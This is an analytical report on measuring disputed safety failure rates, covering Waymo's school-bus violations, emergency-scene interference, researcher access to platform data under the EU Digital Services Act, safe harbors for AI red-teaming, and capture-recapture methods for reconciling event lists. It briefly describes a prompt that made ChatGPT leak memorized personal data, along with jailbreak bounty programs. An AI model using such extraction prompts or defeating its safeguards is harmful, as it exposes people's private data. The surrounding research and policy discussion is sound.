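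Waymo drove about 20 million miles in Austin between January 2025 and June 2026, or 260,000 a week, so 1.5 violations a week come to about 6 per million miles. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. They drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which makes about 13 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo's claim to do better than people around school buses is therefore plausible, perhaps even for the period before the fix. The comparison can't confirm it, because a survey and a camera don't record the same events, and city taxis may meet more buses per mile than the average car does.

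### How to test a claimed fix

The district's figure of 1.5 violations a week also helps in judging whether a fix has worked. If violations continued at that rate and followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of two weeks without one would be only e^(−3), or about 5%. Two weeks without a violation would therefore be fair evidence that something had changed.

Waymo seemed to get almost exactly that, with 13 clear days between the end of the rollout on November 17 and the violation on December 1. But this was weak evidence that the fix had worked, because the schools were closed for Thanksgiving on some of those days. Before the fix, there were about 0.3 violations per school day (19 in roughly 63 days). If the schools closed for all of Thanksgiving week, only four of the 13 days were school days, and the chance that all four would be clear without any improvement is 30%. If they closed only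 on the Thursday and Friday, seven were school days, and the chance is 12%.

Violations can also take days to come to light. The district learned of three of its 19 only between November 18 and November 20, although the last had happened on November 14. A two-week period with no known violations on its final day may later turn out to have had some.

The longer period from November 18 to January 14 makes a better test. It had about 27 school days, allowing a week off for Thanksgiving and two for the winter break. The cameras and the NTSB's account show six violations in that time. The middle row of the table uses Waymo's own estimate that the recalled fault caused at most 12 of the 19 earlier violations.

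| If the fix had | Violations expected | How well six fits |
|---|---|---|
| changed nothing | 8.1 | 30% chance of six or fewer |
| removed the recalled fault and nothing else | 3.0 | 8% chance of six or more |
| removed every cause | 0 | impossible |

The fleet was also growing, which raises the expected number of violations. NHTSA put it at about 2,000 cars in October, and the December recall covered 3,067. Both figures are national, and the first is an estimate, so they don't show how much the fleet grew in Austin. If encounters with school buses there rose by a quarter, the 30% in the table becomes 12% and the 8% becomes 18%, which favors a real reduction.

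By mid-January, the evidence showed that the problem persisted, but not whether the update had partly fixed it or not fixed it at all. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson claimed "material improvement" since the update. That claim could be true even if violations continued, but the district had asked for a guarantee, which a single violation would break.

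### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete.

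This doesn't prove that the fix did nothing, because the period after it was longer. The school year had about 13 weeks before the fix was complete and about 24 after. At a constant rate, 65% of the year's violations would fall in the second period, and a growing fleet would raise that share. "Most" could mean 51%, which would be a lower rate than before. However, NHTSA had asked for incidents going back three years. If its count includes incidents from before the school year, a majority after the fix is worse for Waymo.

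Outsiders can't tell which it is. NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The published numbers don't show that most incidents came after the fix, either. Austin had 19 violations before the fix was complete and six known ones in the two months after it. NHTSA must be counting incidents from later months, from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Its definition is also broader than the district's, covering any allegation known to Waymo that a car passed a bus that was loading, unloading or about to do so.

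Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If that is accurate, and Austin still tickets every pass its cameras record, it is the best evidence so far that the fix, or a later one, worked. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, and the chance of none would be practically zero.

Even so, 20 weeks without a violation do not show that the fault is gone. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is 0.15 violations a week, which is a tenth of the old rate but still about five in a school year. Lowering the limit to a hundredth of the old rate would take 200 school weeks without a violation, or more than five years. Encounter data would allow a much faster check. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, 20 weeks without a failure would put the 95% upper limit at about 1 failure in 13,000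 encounters.

Violations can also go uncited. Nobody issued a ticket for the first event Waymo linked to the recalled fault, which the company found through its own monitoring. Blad reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which may mean that the cars drove well there or that nothing was recording them.

### Blocked ambulances and fire trucks

Crash counts mostly omit a second kind of failure, interference with emergency services. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of such incidents. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to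 hear their solutions.

The letter names no companies and gives no number of incidents, so readers can't check the pattern. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local media reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

Any harm from a delay like that would fall on somebody inside the building, who would not appear in a crash report. Measuring it would require counting the emergency vehicles and scenes that the cars met and recording how long the cars delayed anyone. Fire departments and ambulance services could supply the times and places of their calls, and fleet operators could supply the positions of their cars.

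In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software over a related failure, to improve how its cars respond when police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Whether a rare failure should hold up a safer system

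Waymo's strongest argument for continuing to drive at school hours is that pausing would send its passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. The district's hours cover about a quarter of the week, so if Waymo's driving is spread evenly, a pause would have removed about 64,000 miles a week. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, against 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about one extra injury crash every six weeks.

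Over the same six weeks, the pause would have prevented about nine illegal passes. Judged by the number of injuries alone, it would have been worthwhile only if at least one in nine such passes injured somebody, which is hard to believe. Waymo's refusal to pause was therefore more defensible than it looked.

The argument is weaker after accounting for severity, because most injury crashes are minor, whereas a car that hits a child at a bus stop may well kill the child. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta is 0.22 per million miles. If Austin's is similar, a pause would prevent as many serious injuries as it caused at a rate of about one serious injury per 100 passes, and 25 passes without a collision are far too few to rule that rate out. A pause would also shift risk from children at bus stops to passengers and other road users.

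Waymo also had options between driving everywhere and not driving at all, and it has narrowed its operating domain over other rare failures. It tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy for cars that drove into standing water, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It restricted freeway driving after an earlier recall over construction zones, and in November 2026 it stopped using freeways altogether. That followed 11 incidents in closed lanes, none with a collision or an injury, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo would have lost much more business by not driving during school hours than it does by avoiding flooded roads, and no regulator ordered it to give up those hours.

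The district's condition for ending the pause was impossible to meet, because no number of weeks without a violation can guarantee that a car will always obey the law. A maximum failure rate would have been workable. For example, Waymo could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars during school hours until the software had handled 3,000 stopped buses in a row without a mistake. Waymo could then have been 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and the drivers would have served as backup during the test.

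## How outside researchers get the data

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because it owned the cameras. Few outsiders can record failures themselves this way, so they get evidence from companies, governments, courts or users, or they test the product. Much of the experience with these methods comes from studying social media. The European Union has given researchers a legal right to data from social media companies, but the US crash-reporting order gives them no such right.

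### What companies choose to publish

Companies that publish data voluntarily can reveal things no outsider could measure, such as Waymo's mileage, but they choose the figures and can stop publishing them. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread, in 2024. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms have been closing off data partly to keep rival AI developers from training on it.

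In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers, such as the default time limits Meta has accepted in a US settlement, work. Boutopoulou lead-authored a UK taskforce report on access to social media data. The taskforce gathered evidence for a year and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

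Data that a company does share can contain errors its recipients cannot see. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a huge dataset on the web links its users viewed and shared, which the academics believed covered all US users. In August 2021 the company published a report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. The two should have roughly agreed, because both described what Americans had seen on Facebook, but Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared them and found that they did not. Facebook then admitted that the researchers' dataset left out about half of its US users, as Alba (2021) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Sent Flawed Data to Misinformation Researchers*.

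Facebook had dropped the half of users whose political leaning it could not infer. These users tended to have little interest in political pages, so the remaining half was not a random sample. If 20% of the politically engaged half saw a false story and 5% of the other half did, the dataset would show 20%, but the true share would be 12.5%.

Facebook called the omission an accident and apologized. Careful analysis of the dataset alone would probably not have exposed it, since Giglietto needed a second figure for the same quantity, which Facebook had produced separately. There is no independent second figure for Waymo's mileage, because the mileage the state publishes also comes from Waymo.

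### Government files and court files

Public-records laws let anyone request documents that a government body holds, including documents it got from companies. The agency decides what to release, but the company can object. In January 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application from someone who had requested them. The disputed parts included details of how Waymo planned to handle emergencies and how its cars coped with tunnels and steep hills. A judge granted Waymo an injunction the next month.

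Federal law also gives companies strong protection. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency can withhold commercial information that a company customarily keeps private, at least if the agency promised to keep it private, even if nobody shows that publication would do substantial harm. A records request also can't produce data the government never collected, such as the fleet mileage missing from the federal crash reports.

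Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, can yield more data because a judge can compel it. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it didn't have key data from the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash, The Washington Post reported in 2025. Tesla's lawyer said the company hadn't realized it had the data. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

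Only the lawsuit could have established what Tesla had received. But it took six years, required a death and a family willing to sue, and produced detailed evidence about just one crash, which can't be used to estimate a rate. Courts often seal what companies hand over, and a settlement can end a case before the documents become public at trial.

### Data that users donate and data that researchers collect

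Users can donate copies of what a system showed them to researchers. This is often the only way to learn what individuals see, as opposed to what a company makes available to everyone. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and the company still controls the accounts and software that these donations depend on.

Facebook used that control against the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU). Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers the political ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's own ad archive didn't give the targeting information, and researchers couldn't use it to find political ads that Facebook had failed to include. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to the archive's data feed and to CrowdTangle.

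Facebook gave its reasons in Mike Clark's post *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). According to Clark, the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other information about people who had not agreed to take part. Clark also cited the company's privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

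The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, who had paid to have their names shown to strangers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found that the extension did not collect users' posts or information about their friends. Two days after the ban, the FTC undercut Facebook's legal argument. Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

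Facebook's concern about consent was reasonable, because a volunteer cannot consent for anyone else and some small advertisers use their own names. That was a reason to ask the researchers to delete those names, but it doesn't explain why Facebook also ended their access to CrowdTangle, which had nothing to do with the extension.

Researchers can also scrape public pages, which means collecting them automatically with software. Scraping needs no volunteers and can cover millions of posts, but it misses how many people saw each post and anything the platform had already removed. A platform can block the software or threaten the researchers who wrote it. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, say that X is the most aggressive platform in suing researchers and that in 2021 Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group where Marsh works.

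### Vetted access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give outside researchers access to data, which previously depended on the platforms' permission. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. The article creates two rights, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full.

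| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any qualified researcher, including at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organization |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| What they can get | Whatever the platform shows publicly, in real time where possible | Internal records |
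| Duty to publish results | No | Yes, free of charge |
| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both kinds of applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and show that they need it. They may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. Vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's countermeasures work.

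Suppose a Dutch university wants internal data from TikTok, which has its EU base in Ireland. The researchers can apply to the Dutch regulator, which gives an initial opinion, or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, which decides in either case. Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The regulator has 80 working days to answer, though it can take longer if it explains the delay. If it approves the application, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request". The *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's version with later amendments, then obliges TikTok to provide the data.

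TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must propose an alternative that would still serve the research. The regulator decides within another 15 days. TikTok can go to court or ask for mediation, but the result of mediation doesn't bind the regulator. The law firm Matheson, in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, advises that a platform may have to appeal as soon as the request arrives if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

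The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of implementing rules known as a delegated act, gives the details. It lists examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, how the platform personalized recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. These would supply much of what is missing from the disputes over cars. Records of what users saw provide the exposure, the amount of use that failures are divided by to get a rate, and change logs show which version of the system was running when a failure happened.

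Under the act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a data request, although they can justify stricter conditions. Platforms must provide codebooks so that researchers can interpret the data, and may not restrict the analysis software researchers use. They must also publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can request data that isn't listed.

That last right is hard to use because an applicant must show a need for data that no outsider has seen. According to Bruns's notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that researchers have to imagine what data the platforms hold and that the data catalogues are so far highly superficial.

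### The first year of vetted access

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, which their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer submitted on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's portal opened. The team wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for reported posts and internal moderation guidelines, among other things. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of seven conditions.

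Some of the failures were formal. All three worked at universities but could not prove it because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. Other failures were more substantial and concerned data security and the reasons for requesting those particular data and dates. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They write that they had prepared a grant application when they needed a legal filing, prepared with help from their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. That is a fair lesson, but needing such help favors large, rich universities, and a researcher with good evidence of a local failure may have no such staff.

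By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Eighty working days from that date ended around September 10. According to Bruns's notes from September 16, regulators had not yet approved any applications. If so, all 49 applicants should by then have received a refusal or a notice of delay.

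Less than two weeks earlier, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) had given a conflicting account, in which AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. One of the accounts may be out of date or may count an application as access. The regulators must post an overview of every reasoned request on the portal, so anyone can check. Either way, the new right had produced very little data in its first ten months.

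### The decision against X

The right to public data is older, and the Commission has enforced it. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the total as lower than expected. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

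Much of the decision's detail became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a partly redacted copy as evidence of European censorship. According to Marsh and Seiling, who reviewed the part on data access, X had no defined procedure for applications during the first five months of its legal duty and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It assigned three part-time employees to the work. It asked applicants for more information on one point, then rejected them on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks.

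The Commission also ruled on what the law requires:

- Platforms may not charge researchers for public data, or reject them only because they have no institution or live outside the EU.
- Studies of how people use a platform count, as well as studies of its design, and they can include data from other parts of the world if that helps to explain a risk in the EU.
- A contract that forbids qualified researchers to scrape public data contradicts Article 40(12). They don't need permission first, although a platform that blocks them can make them show that they qualify.

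The third ruling would have helped some earlier researchers, but it covers only public data. The NYU volunteers were donating ads from their own accounts, so the ruling probably would not have protected them. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the breaches. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how a researcher can challenge an unfounded refusal, and they expect platforms to start refusing on other grounds, such as doubts about an applicant's data protection.

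Other cases are less advanced. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list binding commitments from AliExpress and preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data. Conference notes on Snurblog report that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications for access, while X rejected about three quarters. But a high approval rate doesn't guarantee reliable data, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call the data from TikTok's research tool incomplete and buggy.

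### Analysis inside the company's systems

When data are too sensitive to hand over, researchers can log in to a secure environment, run their analysis there and take away only the results. The Irish regulator can require this arrangement under Article 40, and either the platform or a third party can run the servers.

Researchers can see far more this way than a company would publish, but they depend on whoever loads the data, and other researchers may be unable to repeat the work. Meta had more control in its studies of the 2020 US election, where its employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses that outside academics had designed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the work rigorous but described the arrangement in *Science* in 2023 as "independence by permission". The Dutch audit of Tesla's crash data has a similar weakness because the file is sealed,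 and so do some of the assessments that AI companies invite.

A server run by a third party removes some of this dependence, but it doesn't show whether the data were already incomplete when they arrived, as Facebook's dataset was.

### Testing AI models without permission

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot or an image generator directly. A tester can show that a failure is possible and how often a given set of prompts produces it, but not how often it happens to ordinary users, because only the company knows what those users ask. The company can also change the model the next day, in which case the results may no longer apply.

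The developer also controls the account. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, was checking whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) reports that Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened a new account.

Companies need rules against misuse, but a good safety test often looks like misuse. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a researcher has to write what a stalker would write. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so the researcher risks a suspension and possibly a lawsuit. US laws against computer hacking and bypassing copy protection add to the uncertainty. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research,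 but it isn't clear that testing a model for bias or dangerous advice counts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting generative AI research from the copy-protection law, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their services.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. For instance, a university or another independent body could vouch for researchers before they start, or a company could explain each suspension and hear appeals. The independent body matters because a company that picks its own testers can leave out its critics.

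Bad actors could pose as researchers. The legal promise would give them little, since it protects only people who follow the disclosure rules, and those who intend harm ignore the terms of service anyway. Account protection is riskier because it could let an impostor keep access while extracting dangerous material, so applicants need careful vetting. Prosecutors and third parties, such as a film studio whose images a tester reproduces, can still take legal action because a company's promise doesn't bind them.

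A safe harbor protects testers but doesn't ensure that the flaws they find get fixed. In 2023 researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, would sometimes print text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. Such a flaw can also exist in other models and in the products that other companies build on them, but the AI industry had no established system for warning everyone affected.

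*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws, modeled on the one used in computer security. Researchers would fill in a standard report identifying the system and its version and explaining how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not only conventional security holes, and give the researchers who report them a safe harbor. A coordination center would pass each report to every company that might be affected. Standard reports would also make it easier to tell whether several complaints describe the same flaw.

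Developers have adopted parts of these proposals:

- **OpenAI** extended its legal safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. In 2025 it offered a reward for defeating GPT-5's biology safeguards, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.
- **Cohere** allowed adversarial testing by people who disclose what they find, without an explicit legal promise.
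- **Anthropic** had a safe harbor in 2024 for conventional security research and kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. That August it began an invitation-only program that pays for "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics.
- **Meta** had a similar safe harbor in 2024, with the same discretion.
- **Google** also limited its safe harbor to conventional security. The AI bounty program it launched in October 2025 left out jailbreaks and asked users to report them inside the product.

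In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. None of the programs listed above lets an independent body decide who keeps an account. Bounties are also a poor substitute for open testing for checking a safety statistic, because they pay for proof that a safeguard can fail, and a confidentiality agreement can keep even that proof from the public.

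European law may soon give researchers another way to get data. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI will come under Article 40 when the extra duties begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and that many conversations involve no search. They think the rest of the chatbot may qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators agree, researchers could ask how often certain failures occur in real conversations; otherwise, Article 40 won't cover most of what people use ChatGPT for.

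### When a refusal is justified

Companies have three serious reasons to refuse researchers' requests for data: privacy, trade secrets and security. In *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023), the technology industry association CCIA bases the first two on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, intellectual property and the freedom to run a business.

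Privacy is the strongest reason to restrict access, especially to chatbot data, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. Removing names doesn't help much when the text identifies the writer. A company can add random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included, as Facebook did with its dataset of links. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 barely affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 5 useless. This method therefore works for common events but hides rare ones, which are often the subject of a safety dispute. For rare events, it is better to let researchers study the data in a secure environment. Alternatively, the company can run an outsider's query and release only the total, if someone independent checks the work.

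Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding data when a company already sells the data or its competitors publish theirs. The access X gave researchers matched a product that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Several carmakers publish the kind of crash narratives that Tesla withheld. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding source code or the details of a ranking system, but researchers can usually measure failures without either. If the figures are sensitive, such as the number of cars in each neighborhood, a company can publish them a few months late or combine them to cover larger areas.

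Security can justify withholding the exact prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, or the signals a platform uses to catch fake accounts, but rarely the number of times a safeguard failed. As a compromise, computer security researchers usually give a company a deadline, like the 90 days OpenAI got, and then publish whether or not it has acted. A fixed deadline works less well for AI models, because a company may be unable to remove a flaw without retraining the model, and copies of an open model stay flawed after the developer has fixed its own. In those cases researchers can publish the failure rate at the deadline and withhold the method.

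## Methods for settling a disagreement

Researchers who obtain a company's data still have to work out what the two sides disagree about. A sensible procedure puts the cheap steps first, since they can end a dispute before anyone needs confidential records:

1. Restate both claims in the same terms.
2. Check whether they conflict.
3. Match the two lists of events.
4. Recompute the rate under each side's definitions.
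5. Obtain the quantity that is still missing.
6. Decide who bears the burden of proof, and what happens in the meantime.

### Restating both claims

Suppose a driverless taxi company says that its cars get stuck in a traffic lane only once in 20,000 trips. The city's transport department objects that it found 40 stuck taxis last year. In the same terms, the claims are:

| | Company | City |
|---|---|---|
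| Event | Taxi blocks a lane for ten minutes or more | Taxi blocks a lane for five minutes or more |
| Count | 30 | 40 |
| Exposure | 600,000 trips | Unknown |
| Place and period | The whole city, last year | The whole city, last year |
| Source | The cars' logs | Traffic cameras and calls from the public |

These claims could both be true, because some of the city's 40 stoppages may have lasted less than ten minutes. But even one ten-minute stoppage missing from the company's logs would show that the company's count is incomplete, so the lists are worth comparing.

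Two published tools help with the restating. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that starts with the decision the evidence should support and works back to the data needed, whereas evaluators often start with whatever data they have. Scanlon and colleagues wrote the RAVE checklist for studies that compare driverless cars' past crash rates with a benchmark. Its fifteen recommendations break down into 43 items, 28 of them labeled "required". Italics in the table mark items that are recommended but not required.

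| | Evaluation contract | RAVE checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Define the capability and make sure the measured outcome represents it | Ask a specific research question and draw conclusions that follow from it |
| Exposure | Specify the opportunities for failure and a suitable denominator | Match the units of crashes and exposure; *account for differences in exposure* |
| Conditions | Define the conditions that the claim covers | Give the driving locations and say whether a human supervised; *name the system* |
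| Records | Document how events are recorded, classified and made available | Name each data source, its origin, dates and sampling; deal with differences in reporting |
| Analysis | Disclose the procedures and their limitations | Describe the method well enough to repeat it; minimize bias; justify adjustments; identify the main uncertainties; discuss earlier studies; take care in relating minor crashes to severe ones; *test how far the result depends on the method* |
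| Independence | Specify who has access to the data, who builds the comparator and how independent the evaluation is | No item |

RAVE is more useful for checking a finished study, because a reader can mark most items as done or not done. Oddly, it makes accounting for differences in exposure optional, even though that step alone cut the advantage of Tesla's FSD over manual driving from 2.5 times to 1.9 times. The evaluation contract covers independence, which RAVE leaves out, but Lin and colleagues call the contract conceptual and set no standard that a study could fail.

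### Matching the two lists

The two sides should agree on what counts as a match before they compare their lists. In the taxi dispute, they might require the same car, the same street and starting times no more than ten minutes apart. They should also remove any event outside the agreed place, period or definition.

Suppose they use the city's five-minute definition. The company's logs then contain 60 stoppages, the city's list contains 40, and 24 appear in both. That makes 76 different stoppages (60 + 40 − 24), but both sides may have missed others. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total:

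N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (60 × 40) ÷ 24 = 100

The city's list can be used to test how complete the company's list is. The company logged 60 stoppages, including 24 (60%) of the 40 on the city's list. If it also caught 60% of all stoppages, the total was 100, and 24 of them are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 81 to 117, accounting only for chance.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a stoppage on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. This is often false, because conspicuous failures tend to reach both lists. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Splitting the stoppages by length shows the effect:

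| Length of stoppage | Company | City | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes or more | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 |
| Five to ten minutes | 30 | 16 | 6 | 80 |
| All, without splitting | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

The two groups total 120, not 100. Both sides noticed most of the long stoppages but few of the short ones, which made the company's logs look more complete than they were.

Copying between the lists also makes the estimate too low. If the company added eight stoppages to its logs only after the city complained about them, it found 52 independently and the true overlap is 16, which raises the unsplit estimate to 130. If the lists tend to capture different stoppages, for example because the company's logging works best at night and the city's staff mostly watch by day, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Missed matches also inflate the estimate, and overlooking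 four of the 24 would raise the unsplit figure to 120.

An analyst with only two lists can't test whether they are independent. A third list, such as a towing company's records, allows a partial check. The 16 stoppages that only the city recorded are more useful for finding the fault than the estimated total, because the company can look up each one in its data and find out why it is missing from the logs.

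### Recomputing under both definitions

Each side can now calculate the rate that the other wants. The estimate is 40 stoppages in 600,000 trips (1 in 15,000) under the company's ten-minute definition and 120 (1 in 5,000) under the city's five-minute definition. The company had published a rate of 1 in 20,000.

The city's estimate is four times the published rate. The difference in definitions accounts for a factor of three, and missed stoppages for only a factor of 1.33, so it would be wrong to accuse the company of hiding most of its failures. The city could still argue that five minutes is the better threshold, because a fire engine can't wait ten minutes.

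Analysts who try many definitions can pick the one that suits them. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, recommends two steps that would also bind the company: publishing the benchmark, outcomes and statistical methods before a fleet has driven far, and fixing the reporting period before any analysis.

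RAVE recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, the form Tesla uses, because people misjudge differences in miles per crash. For example, an increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50% when the starting figure is 250,000, but by only 25% when it is 750,000.

### Obtaining the missing quantity

The company supplied the figure of 600,000 trips in the example. If the city taxes each ride, its tax receipts provide a second figure. For real driverless fleets, the missing figure is usually mileage.

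Totals are often too coarse to settle a disagreement. The Waymo researchers cite a study of a driverless fleet that first drove in areas of San Francisco where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet expanded into areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above average. Measured against a fixed county benchmark, the fleet would have looked worse as it expanded, even if its driving hadn't changed. Waymo therefore publishes its mileage for each small square of the map.

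When the company won't supply the missing figure, or outsiders have no reason to trust the one it gives, someone has to measure it, calculate it from other records or investigate. Regulators, hospitals and researchers have done this in several ways.

### Measuring again: Volkswagen's diesels

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. Slides by the university's engine research center, CAFEE (2019), list the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and the project award as about $69,387.

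*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers tested cars for nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog. They checked the cars for faults, fitted portable measuring equipment and drove five routes in California covering highways, cities and hills. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

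The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the five routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. But in the official laboratory test, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometer, about half the limit, and the Passat 0.016, just over a third. Cold engines usually pollute more, but they couldn't explain the gap because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests used warm engines.

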